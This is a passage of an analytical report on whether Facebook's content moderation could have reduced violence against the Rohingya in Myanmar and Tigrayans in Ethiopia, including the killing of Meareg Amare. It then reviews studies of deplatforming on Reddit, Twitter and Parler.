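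The IIMM evidence shows that the army promoted hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook while its soldiers were burning Rohingya villages, but not how much violence the posts caused.

Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, 37 because the people behind them had hidden who they were and six because it linked them to human rights violations. A toxicity classifier would not have revealed that a celebrity page belonged to the army.

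### What Facebook changed in 2018 and after

Early in 2018, Facebook banned the nationalist group Ma Ba Tha, along with Wirathu and other nationalist monks. By June, it had hired more than 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers, or about one for every 300,000 users. In August, it banned 20 people and organizations with links to the military, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. By December, it had also removed 425 pages, 17 groups and 135 accounts for hiding who ran them. It also built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. In February 2021, weeks after the army seized power, Facebook banned the rest of the military.

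The bans were hard to enforce. Graphika's *Myanmar Military Network* describes another network that Facebook took down before the November 2020 election. The activists wrote in 2022 that most of the main figures in the anti-Rohingya campaign still had a presence on the platform. That year, the campaign group Global Witness got Facebook to approve eight test advertisements containing real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya.

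These measures came too late to prevent the mass flight. About 1,700 Rohingya a month had left for Bangladesh since the start of 2018, or some 13,000 by mid-August. About 98% of the 725,000 refugees had therefore fled before Facebook banned the monks, and nearly all had fled before it banned the generals.

The measures might still have reduced later violence or protests. Ja used the ACLED conflict database to count religious and ethnic riots, protests against minorities, and protests led by monks. The last two categories overlap.

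| Year | Riots | Protests against minorities | Protests led by monks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20 | 19 | 59 |
| 2013 | 39 | 21 | 27 |
| 2014 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| 2015 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| 2016 | 4 | 19 | 28 |
| 2017 | 10 | 36 | 40 |
| 2018 | 6 | 18 | 7 |
| 2019 | 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Protests led by monks fell by about 80% in 2018, which fits the activists' view that the ban on Ma Ba Tha was critical in checking the movement. But they had also fallen by 80% between 2012 and 2014, when Facebook had almost no moderation in Burmese, and they tripled in 2019 with the ban in place. A fall from the 2017 peak was likely anyway. In 2020, the pandemic kept people at home.

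The same reasoning would make the 2021 ban look disastrous, since the coup led to a civil war. Facebook banned the army because of the coup, so we can't tell from the violence that followed whether the ban worked.

### Whether moderation would have prevented the attacks

If Facebook contributed to the attacks, there would have been less violence without it. The claim that moderation would have prevented the attacks is much stronger. It is true only if Facebook would have found the harmful posts in time, the same messages could not have reached people another way, and the attackers depended on those messages.

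The army doesn't seem to have depended on Facebook posts. In early August 2017, before the attacks on the security posts, it flew soldiers from two infantry divisions into Rakhine, while the authorities recruited local men into the security forces and others received weapons. The army had used the same tactics on a smaller scale in October 2016. The soldiers attacked villages across a wide area in such similar ways that the UN mission inferred a single command. The constitution gave the elected government little power over the army, so a calmer public might not have stopped the army.

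Hatred of the Rohingya also spread offline. Wirathu preached to crowds in northern Rakhine in May and July 2017, and newspapers carried inflammatory reports. In 2012, when Facebook was only beginning to spread in Myanmar, violence in Rakhine forced more than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, from their homes.

Moderation might have done more to discourage civilians from taking part. Local men mostly looted and burned houses, but some also killed. The mission found that the army had organized them, so they are less likely to have acted because of something they read online. Still, months of posts about Muslim terrorists may have made some more willing to join. If better moderation had prevented 1% of the roughly 10,000 deaths, it would have saved 100 lives, but no one could detect an effect of that size in data from Myanmar.

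Much of this would have required Facebook to act against powerful people. At the height of the operations, Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army that was attacking the Rohingya, posted that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". People who deny that the Rohingya belong in Myanmar call them "Bengali". The post contained no obscenity or explicit threat, so a toxicity classifier could easily have missed it. Facebook would have had to recognize what those words meant coming from the army's commander, and then ban him a year earlier than it did.

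The case for moderation is stronger in Mandalay, where a false rumour spread quickly among civilians and a reviewer who knew the city might have stopped it before a crowd gathered. Tähtinen's finding that mobile coverage had no general link with ethnic conflict in Myanmar doesn't rule this out, because a few riots like Mandalay's would hardly affect a national average.

American courts haven't decided whether Facebook contributed to the violence. Rohingya refugees sued Meta for $150 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit* (2024). They argued that the company had designed Facebook to encourage hateful content. A district court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), but on the ground that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online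 companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what users post.

Two of the three judges disagreed with the precedent they had to follow, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June 2026. The court ruled on Meta's immunity and never tested the claim that Facebook's design had incited violence, so the dismissal isn't evidence that Facebook was harmless.

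### A comparison between townships

Ja's thesis estimates the effect of the 2018 measures statistically. Its abstract links the measures to an 11.59% rise in hate incidents in townships with more Facebook users, but the thesis's tables don't support this.

Ja used a difference-in-differences design. It compares townships where at least 24% of people use Facebook with the rest, before and after 28 February 2018:

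log(1 + incidentsᵢₜ) = β₁ × high Facebookᵢ + β₂ × afterₜ + β₃ × (high Facebookᵢ × afterₜ) + controlsᵢ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i is a township and t is a date. The coefficient β₁ is the overall gap between townships with more and fewer Facebook users, and β₃ is the change in that gap after the measures. The 11.59% comes from β₁, so it isn't a change after 2018. The relevant estimates are those for β₃.

| Outcome | β₃ | Standard error |
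|---|---|---|
| All hate incidents | +0.042 | 0.096 |
| Protests against minorities | +0.477 | 0.144 |
| Protests led by monks | +0.208 | 0.115 |
| Riots | −0.113 | 0.107 |

The estimate for all hate incidents combined is less than half its standard error, so the data are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change. Only the estimate for protests against minorities is significant at the 5% level, and ACLED classes such protests as peaceful.

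Even the 11.59% gap is unreliable. Ja measured Facebook use only once for each township, so the township term γᵢ already absorbs any lasting difference between places with more and fewer users, and β₁ can't be estimated separately. As Ja added different controls, β₁ moved from −0.039 to +0.116, while β₃ and the share of variation the model explained stayed exactly the same. The controls had added no information, so the change in β₁'s sign is not evidence about Facebook's effect.

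Another problem with the significant result for protests is that the 403 observations appear to include only dates on which a relevant event took place. Suppose a township had ten such dates before the measures, with a protest against minorities on five of them. Afterwards it had only two such dates, with a protest on both. The average would double from 0.5 to 1 protest per date even though the number of protests fell from five to two. Something similar may have happened here, because the national count of these protests fell from 36 in 2017 to 18 in 2018.

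The thesis also counts riots, protests and explosions but leaves out ACLED's category for violence against civilians, so it can't measure whether moderation affected killings by the army. Its estimates of Facebook use come from a tool for advertisers and probably date from years after the measures. In one place they exceed 100% of the population. Most Rohingya had left before the "after" period began, which alone could have changed where incidents took place. The government also shut down the internet in parts of Rakhine in 2019.

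A better study would include every township and month, including those without riots, and measure Facebook use before 2018. It would still have too few riots, since the thesis lists only 105 from 2011 to 2020. Even if researchers had randomly divided the country in half for that whole period, they could have reliably detected only a fall in riots of more than about 40%.

### An audit of Facebook in 2025 and 2026

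Researchers can measure more directly whether Facebook now removes hate in Burmese. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports the group's search of Facebook, Telegram and TikTok from August 2025 to July 2026 for posts serious enough that international human rights law would allow or require restrictions. The group found 232 on Facebook, more than half of them about the Rohingya.

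The group watched each Facebook post for a month, then used ordinary accounts with no visible link to the group to report those that were still up. If Facebook rejected a report, the group appealed.

| Stage | Posts gone | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| After one month, before the group reported any | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After reports | 135 | 97 (42%) |
| After appeals | 148 | 84 (36%) |

Facebook removed only three posts after reports and another 13 after appeals. Most report rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most appeal rejections came after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closed some reports automatically at a deadline, although batch processing could produce the same pattern. The activists had described a similar problem, with Facebook closing unread reports before 2018.

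Of the posts the group found, 57% disappeared in the first month. We can't use this figure to estimate how much of all hate speech in Myanmar Facebook removed, because the group found posts through keywords, recommendations and tips from other organizations, which didn't give it a representative sample. If Facebook deleted a post within minutes, the group would probably never have seen it, which makes moderation look worse than it was. Some users may also have deleted their own posts, which makes moderation look better than it was. Facebook's notice doesn't distinguish these posts from the ones it removed itself.

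Human Rights Myanmar also judged the posts by its own reading of international law. It expected the posts it reported to break Facebook's rules too, but Meta had loosened those rules in January 2025, so reviewers may have followed them correctly when they rejected some of the reports. Without a similar audit from 2017 or 2024, the figures can't show whether moderation in Myanmar has improved since the attacks or worsened since the rule change.

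Only about 1% of the Facebook posts called for imminent physical harm, partly because the group, for ethical reasons, reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the data. Three-quarters of the posts mocked or insulted people for their identity, and 61% portrayed a whole group as criminals or a threat. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Facebook would remove a call to attack a village that night.

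The group found 301 posts on Telegram, more than on Facebook. Calls for physical harm made up 13% of the posts from Telegram and TikTok combined. Telegram's count may be higher because people moved there after Facebook banned them, or because of where the group searched and what each platform deleted before anyone saw it.

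## Judging an alleged failure to moderate: Facebook in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, critics can identify the posts, the people who reported them and the man who died, whereas in Myanmar they could rarely connect a killing to a particular Facebook post. Gunmen shot Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in November 2021, 20 days after his son first asked Facebook to remove two posts about him. The case is strong evidence that Facebook ignored a clear warning. It is harder to establish that removing the posts would have saved him, and we can't infer from a single killing how much moderation would have changed the war.

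### The war and Facebook's reach

On 4 November 2020, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed launched a military operation against the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray, after accusing its forces of attacking army bases. The war spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions and lasted until a peace deal in November 2022. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that 500,000 civilians died from violence, famine and the collapse of health services (cited in Getachew and Muhumuza, 2026, *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters peace deal*).

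Facebook had about 6.4 million users in Ethiopia in 2021, or 5.3% of the population, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). Its influence reached beyond its users, because the country has few strong media organizations and journalists used Facebook to find news. In October 2019, the opposition politician Jawar Mohammed posted that he believed his life was in danger because the government wanted to withdraw his police guards. Protests broke out across the Oromia region, and 86 people died in two days, some at the hands of security forces and others in fighting between communities. Jawar then posted a call for calm, and the violence soon stopped, though it might have died down anyway. The start of the protests shows how fast one post could bring people onto the streets, even one that a toxicity classifier would probably not have flagged.

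The government cut off Tigray's internet and telephones for nearly two years, starting the day after the war began. People there could hardly use Facebook, so moderation would mostly have affected how people elsewhere treated Tigrayans. In Amhara and in the capital, Addis Ababa, neighbours reported Tigrayans to the police, and vigilantes helped security forces check identity cards. Better moderation might have discouraged some of this, but it could have done little about the famine.

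### What moderation Facebook had

Internal documents that Frances Haugen made public show that Facebook was poorly prepared. In 2020, it had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia, although it ranked the country as at risk. It planned to extend its automated systems to Amharic and Oromo in the first half of 2021, and an Amharic classifier was working by that summer. In another document from 2021, the company described the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and rated its ability to handle violent and inciting content there at zero out of three.

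Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, employed about 25 people to review Ethiopian posts in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. That is one reviewer for every 256,000 users, a slightly better ratio than Myanmar's in mid-2018. Former reviewers said they had to decide each case in 50 to 55 seconds, which Sama denies. At that pace, 25 people working six hours each could check only about 10,000 items a day. If every user wrote one post or comment a day, the reviewers could check about one in 650.

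Such a small team needs a classifier or user reports to direct it to the worst posts. But an internal study found that Ethiopian users were less likely to complete a report than users in any other at-risk country. Facebook blamed low digital literacy, though its reporting tools were also confusing and lacked local languages. One reviewer told Amnesty International that reviewers who noticed a new hateful term could wait months for an answer from the company.

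Facebook sounded more confident in public. Facebook (2021) described a special team for Ethiopia's June 2021 election and its efforts to remove hate speech and incitement. Around the same time, an employee wrote internally that the company lacked "human review capacity" for the country. In a statement quoted by Media Matters, an American media watchdog, Facebook said it had added staff and now supported Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, which are four of Ethiopia's about 85 languages.

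Powerful users posed a different problem. Facebook removed a post in which Abiy urged citizens to "bury" the Tigrayan forces advancing on the capital. But a July 2021 post in which he called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" was still up in October 2023, with more than 8,000 shares. Abiy and his supporters also used "junta" for the TPLF, and the word came to mean any Tigrayan. A classifier can't distinguish posts about the party's leaders from posts about ordinary Tigrayans by that word alone.

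### Emergency measures and the "soft actions" memo

A platform can also slow the spread of posts without deciding which ones are hateful. In November 2021, a year into the war, Facebook said it had limited the spread of posts in Ethiopia that had already passed through more than two people. *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021), the company's account of its measures, called the country one of its highest priorities. Amnesty International asked whether Meta had also used the emergency measures it had prepared for the 2020 American election, but Meta did not answer that question.

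Facebook's own experiments suggested that such limits work, at least on posts. In 2019, an employee reported that limiting reshares had reduced the spread of calls to violence but had also lowered "meaningful social interactions", a measure that Facebook used to rank posts. In a version of this measure that probably dates from 2020, a comment counted ten times as much as a reshare. The company excluded some comments, such as those of a single character, but the document describing this version mentions no exception for hateful ones. A comment calling for someone's death could therefore push a post up the feed as much as a friendly one.

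A memo from April 2020 discusses "soft actions", which reduce the spread of posts without removing them. Its author wrote of Mark Zuckerberg, "Mark doesn't think we should go broad", and added that the company wouldn't launch measures that materially reduced MSI. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, takes the memo as evidence that Facebook preferred soft actions to removal to protect MSI, while Amnesty International takes it as evidence that Zuckerberg blocked soft actions for the same reason.

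The quoted lines fit Amnesty's reading better because they are about how widely to use soft actions and don't compare them with removal. But the memo also names Ethiopia as a country where Facebook would try these measures temporarily. It therefore shows that the company weighed safety against engagement, but doesn't prove that Zuckerberg stopped a particular measure in Ethiopia. The memo was also written seven months before the war began.

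### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare taught at Bahir Dar University in Amhara and had lived among Amharic speakers for 40 years. Amnesty International reconstructed the events of late 2021 from interviews with his family, press reports and court documents.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October | "BDU Staff", an anonymous Facebook page with over 50,000 followers, posts his photo and claims he is "hiding" at the university after carrying out "abuses" |
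| 10 October | The page names his neighbourhood and accuses him of helping to massacre people |
| 14 October | His son Abrham starts reporting the posts |
| October | Local organizations that advise Meta flag them through a special channel and in two video calls, and Meta agrees only to monitor them |
| 3 November | Gunmen follow him home from the university and shoot him |
| 11 November | Facebook tells Abrham that the posts broke its rules and removes them |

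Abrham also told Amnesty International that one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022, so Facebook may have missed a copy.

The son and the local organizations had already pointed out the posts to Facebook, so it didn't need a better classifier to find them, although one might have caught them earlier. According to one of those organizations, Facebook staff replied that they were "not arbiters of the truth". But staff could see the danger without settling whether the accusations were true, because the page had published a man's photo and whereabouts during an ethnic war, and commenters were urging each other to go to his house.

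### What earlier removal could have changed

To conclude that Facebook could have saved Meareg, we need to believe that the posts led the killers to act and that removing the posts would have stopped them.

There is some evidence that the killers had seen the posts. In an account published by Amnesty International, Abrham says eyewitnesses heard the gunmen call his father a "junta" and a TPLF agent who was "hiding and living with us". The word "junta" is weak evidence because it was so common, but the claim that he was hiding matches the post of 9 October. Abrham wasn't there and heard this from neighbours, although he says the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission's local branch confirmed their accounts.

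Other facts suggest that Meareg was in danger even without the posts. The gunmen reportedly wore the uniform of the Amhara Special Forces, a regional force that could have found a well-known professor without Facebook. Police in the same city had detained a Tigrayan woman in December 2020 after a group of men recognized her ethnicity from her name. Militants also seized Meareg's house and car, so they may have wanted his property. The posts may still have made him a target ahead of other Tigrayans, or convinced the killers that nobody would object. His widow said that friendly neighbours began to avoid the couple after the posts appeared.

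The effect of removal would also have depended on its timing. If Facebook had deleted the first post within an hour, few of the page's followers would have seen it. But nobody would have reported it by then, and a classifier might have given a low score to an accusation without slurs. The comments would have been easier to catch, since some called him a "snake" and others urged an attack. If Facebook had instead acted on 15 October, a day after Abrham's first report, the post would already have been up for six days, and the killers might have seen it. Removal would still have stopped new readers from finding it and new commenters from encouraging an attack during the 19 days before the killing.

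Suppose there was a 60% chance that the posts moved the killers to act, and a 50% chance that removing them on 15 October would have prevented this. Removal would then have had a 30% chance of saving Meareg. Both figures are guesses, and other reasonable guesses could give 5% or 60%. Abrham's belief that his father would be alive if Facebook had acted is plausible, but nobody can prove it. Facebook didn't need proof to act, because removing two posts that accused a private person of mass murder would have had so little downside that even a 5% chance of saving Meareg was reason enough.

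### What one case can and can't tell us

A traced case can show where moderation failed, which a statistical study of attacks usually can't. If attacks in Bahir Dar hadn't fallen after Facebook hired more reviewers, we couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether the reviewers had missed the posts, seen them too late or decided to leave them up. In Meareg's case, we know Facebook was aware of the posts and chose to wait. More reviewers might not have helped if they had followed the same policy.

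But a traced case can't show how often such posts lead to violence. Investigators look into a post because somebody died, and they rarely hear about people who were accused in similar posts but never attacked. Suppose posts accused 1,000 Tigrayans in Amhara and attackers killed 10 of them (1%). If attackers also killed 45 of 9,000 similar people whom no post mentioned (0.5%), the posts would seem to have doubled the risk. About five of the ten deaths would then be due to the posts, but nobody could tell from these figures which five. Even the doubling might be misleading, because people write posts about prominent Tigrayans, whom attackers might have singled out anyway.

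Amnesty International describes a second case in which killings followed Facebook posts. In December 2020, several pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in Oromia, of supporting an armed Oromo group. Militiamen killed him and his son about two years later, and relatives said the killers repeated the accusations. The long gap makes the posts a less convincing cause than in Meareg's case, though some were still online in May 2023. One post also named eight other people. Finding out what happened to them would be a small first step toward the comparison that a single case can't provide.

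### Amnesty's findings and Meta's reply

Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed to serious human rights abuses against Tigrayans. Between February and July 2023, its researchers studied the leaked documents and interviewed six people affected by the abuse, along with nine journalists, moderators and other experts. Amnesty chose four people's stories as illustrations, so they can't show what was typical. Two of the four, including an Amnesty employee, are suing Meta, and Amnesty is formally an interested party in the lawsuit.

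Under the UN standards that Amnesty applied, a company "contributes" to a harm if its actions or omissions materially raise the risk, even if they wouldn't have caused the harm alone. The evidence that Facebook neglected Ethiopia gives reasonably good support to the conclusion that it contributed in this sense.

Amnesty's claim that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of Tigrayans is less certain. Facebook's software ranks the posts in each feed, so it must have affected who saw the hateful ones. But Amnesty had no figures for how many more people saw them than would have with a different feed, such as a chronological one. Measuring the difference would require Facebook to release the posts' viewing records or the results of an experiment.

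Meta replied that it fundamentally disagreed with the findings and couldn't respond in full because of the lawsuit. It had earlier told Amnesty that it invested in detection technology for Ethiopia in 2021, simplified its reporting tools and hired more Ethiopians. Neither statement explains why Meta left the posts about Meareg up for a month.

### The Oversight Board and the test with hateful adverts

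Facebook's classifier worked in the case that the Oversight Board decided in December 2021, but the company overruled it. In July 2021, a user wrote in Amharic that TPLF forces had killed and raped people and looted property in Raya Kobo, a district in Amhara, with help from Tigrayan civilians. The post ended with a promise to win freedom "through struggle". The classifier flagged the post, and two Amharic-speaking reviewers agreed to remove it. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, the company then decided the removal was an error and restored the post.

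The Board found that the post broke Facebook's rule against inciting violence. Some readers had responded with calls for revenge. But the decision was difficult because, as the Board noted, Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas where fighting took place, and people relied on Facebook for news of it. Amnesty later documented killings, rape and looting by Tigrayan forces in Amhara, so an accusation against the fighters could well have been true. The claim about civilians was more dangerous because it gave readers a reason to attack their Tigrayan neighbours.

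The Board also recommended that, within six months, Meta commission an independent study of how people had used its platforms to spread hatred and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta replied that not all of this "may be feasible in terms of timing, data science or approach", as NDTV reported. In October 2023, Amnesty International still saw no evidence that Meta had begun such a study.

Global Witness tested Facebook with hateful advertisements in Ethiopia, as it had in Myanmar. Facebook failed again, according to a June 2022 Guardian report that Amnesty International cites. Such tests reveal serious gaps, but they don't measure how many hateful posts Facebook misses, because the testers choose the examples and Facebook screens advertisements separately from posts.

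### Measuring the effect on the war

None of this evidence isolates the effect of moderation on violence in Ethiopia. In 2023, a UN commission of human rights experts concluded that online hate had stoked tensions between communities and that Facebook had been too slow to respond. The commission did not determine how much online hate had added to the violence, and it called for further independent investigation. Amnesty presented its own report as that investigation, but interviews and leaked documents can't show how much less violence there would have been with better moderation.

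Researchers could try a difference-in-differences study of attacks on civilians around the launch of the Amharic and Oromo classifiers in 2021. But Facebook chose these languages partly because of the risk of offline violence, and the front line moved hundreds of kilometres that year. An army's arrival could easily have increased attacks after the launch, even if the classifiers prevented some. Any study would also need to account for internet shutdowns.

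### The Kenyan lawsuit and the new war

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with Amnesty employee Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. They want the court to make Facebook stop recommending hateful content, hire more moderators and pay into a victims' fund, reported at $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over an American company and that its terms of service required users to sue in the United States.

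In April 2025, the High Court ruled that it could hear the case because reviewers in Nairobi were moderating Facebook when the petitioners sued. It also found the questions important enough for a bench of several judges, according to Gathimba. On 12 November 2026, the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence from the petitioners. The April ruling didn't decide whether Facebook contributed to Meareg's death, but the judges may have to examine that question if the case goes to trial. American courts avoided a similar question in the Rohingya case by ruling that Meta was immune.

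In September 2026, the TPLF and six other opposition groups formed an alliance to overthrow Abiy's party, and war resumed in the north. By early October, a militia allied with the government had claimed control of Tigray's capital, Mekelle, according to The Irish Times' *Ethiopian government forces claim control of Tigray's capital* (2026). allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) put much of eastern and central Tigray under federal control by mid-October, but a rebel commander vowed to fight on, according to ABC News' *Ethiopia's Tigray rebels urged to disarm as commander vows to fight on* (2026).

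The new war gives researchers a chance to track accusations as they appear, instead of starting only from the deaths. They could record everyone whom Facebook posts accuse of helping the enemy, report the posts at once, and note how quickly Facebook removes them and whether anyone attacks the accused. This would show how often an accusation like the one against Meareg is followed by an attack. It wouldn't fully isolate the effect of moderation, because slow removals might still be more common in the most violent areas.

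## Banning accounts and groups, and following where they go

Deleting a hateful post leaves its author free to write another for the same followers, while a ban takes away the author's account and audience. Closing a group also separates its members from each other. If online hate adds to violence mainly by helping attackers coordinate, bans should prevent more attacks than deleting posts does. But banned organizers can start again elsewhere and take their most loyal followers with them. Most studies can't detect this because they only follow people on the platform that imposed the ban.

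### Two forums on Reddit

In 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 people from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. It matched each person with a similar user who had posted in related forums that stayed open.

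To measure hate, the researchers listed the 100 words most distinctive of each forum, then kept only the words that people mostly used hatefully. This left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit (matched users) | 21% (10%) | 19% (16%) |
| Members who deleted their accounts (matched users) | 12% (11%) | 21% (13%) |
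| Fall in members' extra use of hate words, short list | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in members' extra use of distinctive words, full list | 82% | 59% |

"Extra use" is how much more often members used these words than matched users did. Even a 59% fall is large, but it probably overstates how much members changed. Many of the words were the forums' own slang, so someone who switched to other insults or another target would appear to have reformed. The figures from before the ban also seem to include posts in the closed forums, in which case part of the drop came simply from closing them.

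It is more telling that former members didn't spread the problem to the rest of Reddit. They at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other forums after the first ban and in 275 after the second, but the use of hate words there did not change significantly. Some members set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that the ban worked for Reddit, though it may have moved the behaviour to other websites.

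Reddit closed thousands more forums in June 2020 but let their members keep their accounts. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) studied nearly every comment on the site and concluded that closing toxic forums can reduce hate speech without making people use the platform less. By contrast, the browser extension that hid toxic posts had cut time on Facebook by 9%.

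### Removing the leaders of hate organizations

A platform can also remove a group's leaders without removing its followers. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. They tracked 26,359 people, a 10% sample of those who had recently seen more than four of the removed members' posts or interacted with them. Because Facebook acted against each organization as soon as its investigators had enough evidence, the researchers could use followers of organizations it had not yet acted against as a comparison group.

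Followers had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. The removals cut this by nearly half a post, or about 10%. Followers saw less hate from other people as well as from the removed leaders. They also wrote slightly fewer hateful posts themselves, but they wrote less overall, so the hateful share stayed the same.

The followers who had seen the most of the leaders' posts initially viewed and wrote more hateful content after the removals, but within two months they were doing both less than expected. To see both changes, researchers had to look at these followers separately and track them for more than a few weeks.

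The later fall among these close followers is hard to interpret. They may have lost interest once they stopped seeing the organization's propaganda, or they may have found it on another platform and stopped looking for it on Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that followers still in touch with the organization would have kept posting hate on Facebook. That seems likely for some, but a committed member who had just watched Facebook remove several hundred associates might be careful to post hate only on other platforms.

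The estimates also come from only six removals. Views of hateful posts jumped when the George Floyd protests began during the study, and the comparison accounts for that jump only if the protests affected the followers of all six organizations similarly.

### Twitter after the attack on the Capitol

On 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users. They found that less misinformation circulated after the suspensions, both from the suspended accounts and from people who had followed them. Many users who had spread misinformation but were not suspended also left Twitter.

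McCabe and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the fall the suspensions caused, because the riot and the reaction to it happened in the same week. They also measured misinformation, not hate, and a false claim about voting machines can anger people without threatening any group.

Trump's own suspension has the same timing problem. In *The effects of online content moderation*, Müller and Schwarz found that the toxicity of tweets by Trump's followers fell by about 25% compared with a representative sample of American users. The drop was larger among Republicans and extended to people who didn't follow Trump but followed someone who did. But Trump's followers had more reason than other users to be angry about the election in early January, and some of that anger would probably have faded anyway after the new president took office.

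A platform's users can also become more divided even as its average toxicity falls. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked 1,778 people who had answered a survey around the 2020 election and estimated their political positions from the news sites they linked to. Right after the suspensions, these users moved away from the political centre by about the distance between The Washington Post and HuffPost, then drifted back over the following year. Similar users on Reddit showed neither change, which makes it less likely that the news alone explains the pattern.

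But by April 2022, a quarter of the Twitter accounts were inactive or gone, and conservatives were more likely to have left. If the most extreme people stopped posting, the remaining tweets would look more moderate even if nobody had changed their mind.

The effects of banning less famous people are not confused with those of the Capitol attack. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) used 49 million tweets to study Twitter's bans of Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. People talked about all three much less, and their supporters became less active and less toxic, but the study covered only Twitter. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) used a broader measure and found the reduction its title describes. It covered 101 influencers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to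 Online Figures*. Bans therefore seem to shrink an influencer's general audience, although a few hundred devoted followers would barely affect a measure of overall attention.

### Following banned communities to other sites

To see what happens to those followers, researchers have to look at where they go. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) did this for r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and r/incels, a forum for men who believe they can't find a partner. Both communities moved from Reddit to their own websites. *The Great Ban* (2024), a study of Reddit's 2020 closures, reports that activity dropped significantly after such moves. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the wider research as showing that activity drops significantly but the users who remain active become more harmful.

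Communities differ in how well they survive a ban. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, followed banned Reddit communities to Voat, a Reddit clone with hardly any moderation. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory held together better than members of r/fatpeoplehate. A ban may strengthen the belief that powerful people are hiding the truth, while people who came to laugh at photos can easily find other entertainment.

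Counting activity on one new site can be misleading. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that posts about moving to Voat don't prove that particular people moved, and that Voat was only one possible destination. Newcomers may also affect existing users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that Voat had ordinary forums about games and technology, whose norms could change if enough newcomers arrived.

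Toxicity scores are a poor guide to whether banned users become less hostile after moving to another platform, because the scores can also fall when users have fewer people to insult. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, followed users banned from Twitter to Gettr, a network popular with American conservatives. *The Great Ban* reports that research on this migration found politically polarized users were less toxic on fringe platforms because they met fewer opponents there.

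Uneven rules between platforms can turn the most lenient one into a safe haven. Thomas and Wahedi report that the political scientist Tamar Mitts found in a 2021 working paper, *Banned*, that banned organizations can rebuild on other platforms. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members on each of four platforms, and three of the platforms ban it. If half of the banned members give up and the rest move to the fourth platform, the movement shrinks from 4,000 members to 2,500. But all 2,500 are now on one platform, where they can organize more easily and nobody removes their posts.

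There is some evidence of such spillovers. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Rizzi in which a stricter hate speech policy reduced hate on Twitter but pushed some of it to Parler, another network with little moderation. Groups can also start using a new platform without leaving the old ones, as Germany's far right did when it used Telegram alongside the large platforms.

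### When Parler went offline

Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, after the Capitol attack. Parler had about 2.3 million daily users and stayed offline until 25 February. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied the shutdown with data from 112,705 Americans who let the research company Nielsen track the sites and apps they visited. This allowed them to count people who only read posts, whom most studies miss.

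They compared 344 Parler users with similar users of other fringe platforms. The table shows, in percentage points, how the shutdown changed a Parler user's chance of visiting each kind of site on a given day.

| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other fringe platforms, such as Gab and Rumble | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All fringe platforms together | No significant change | No significant change |

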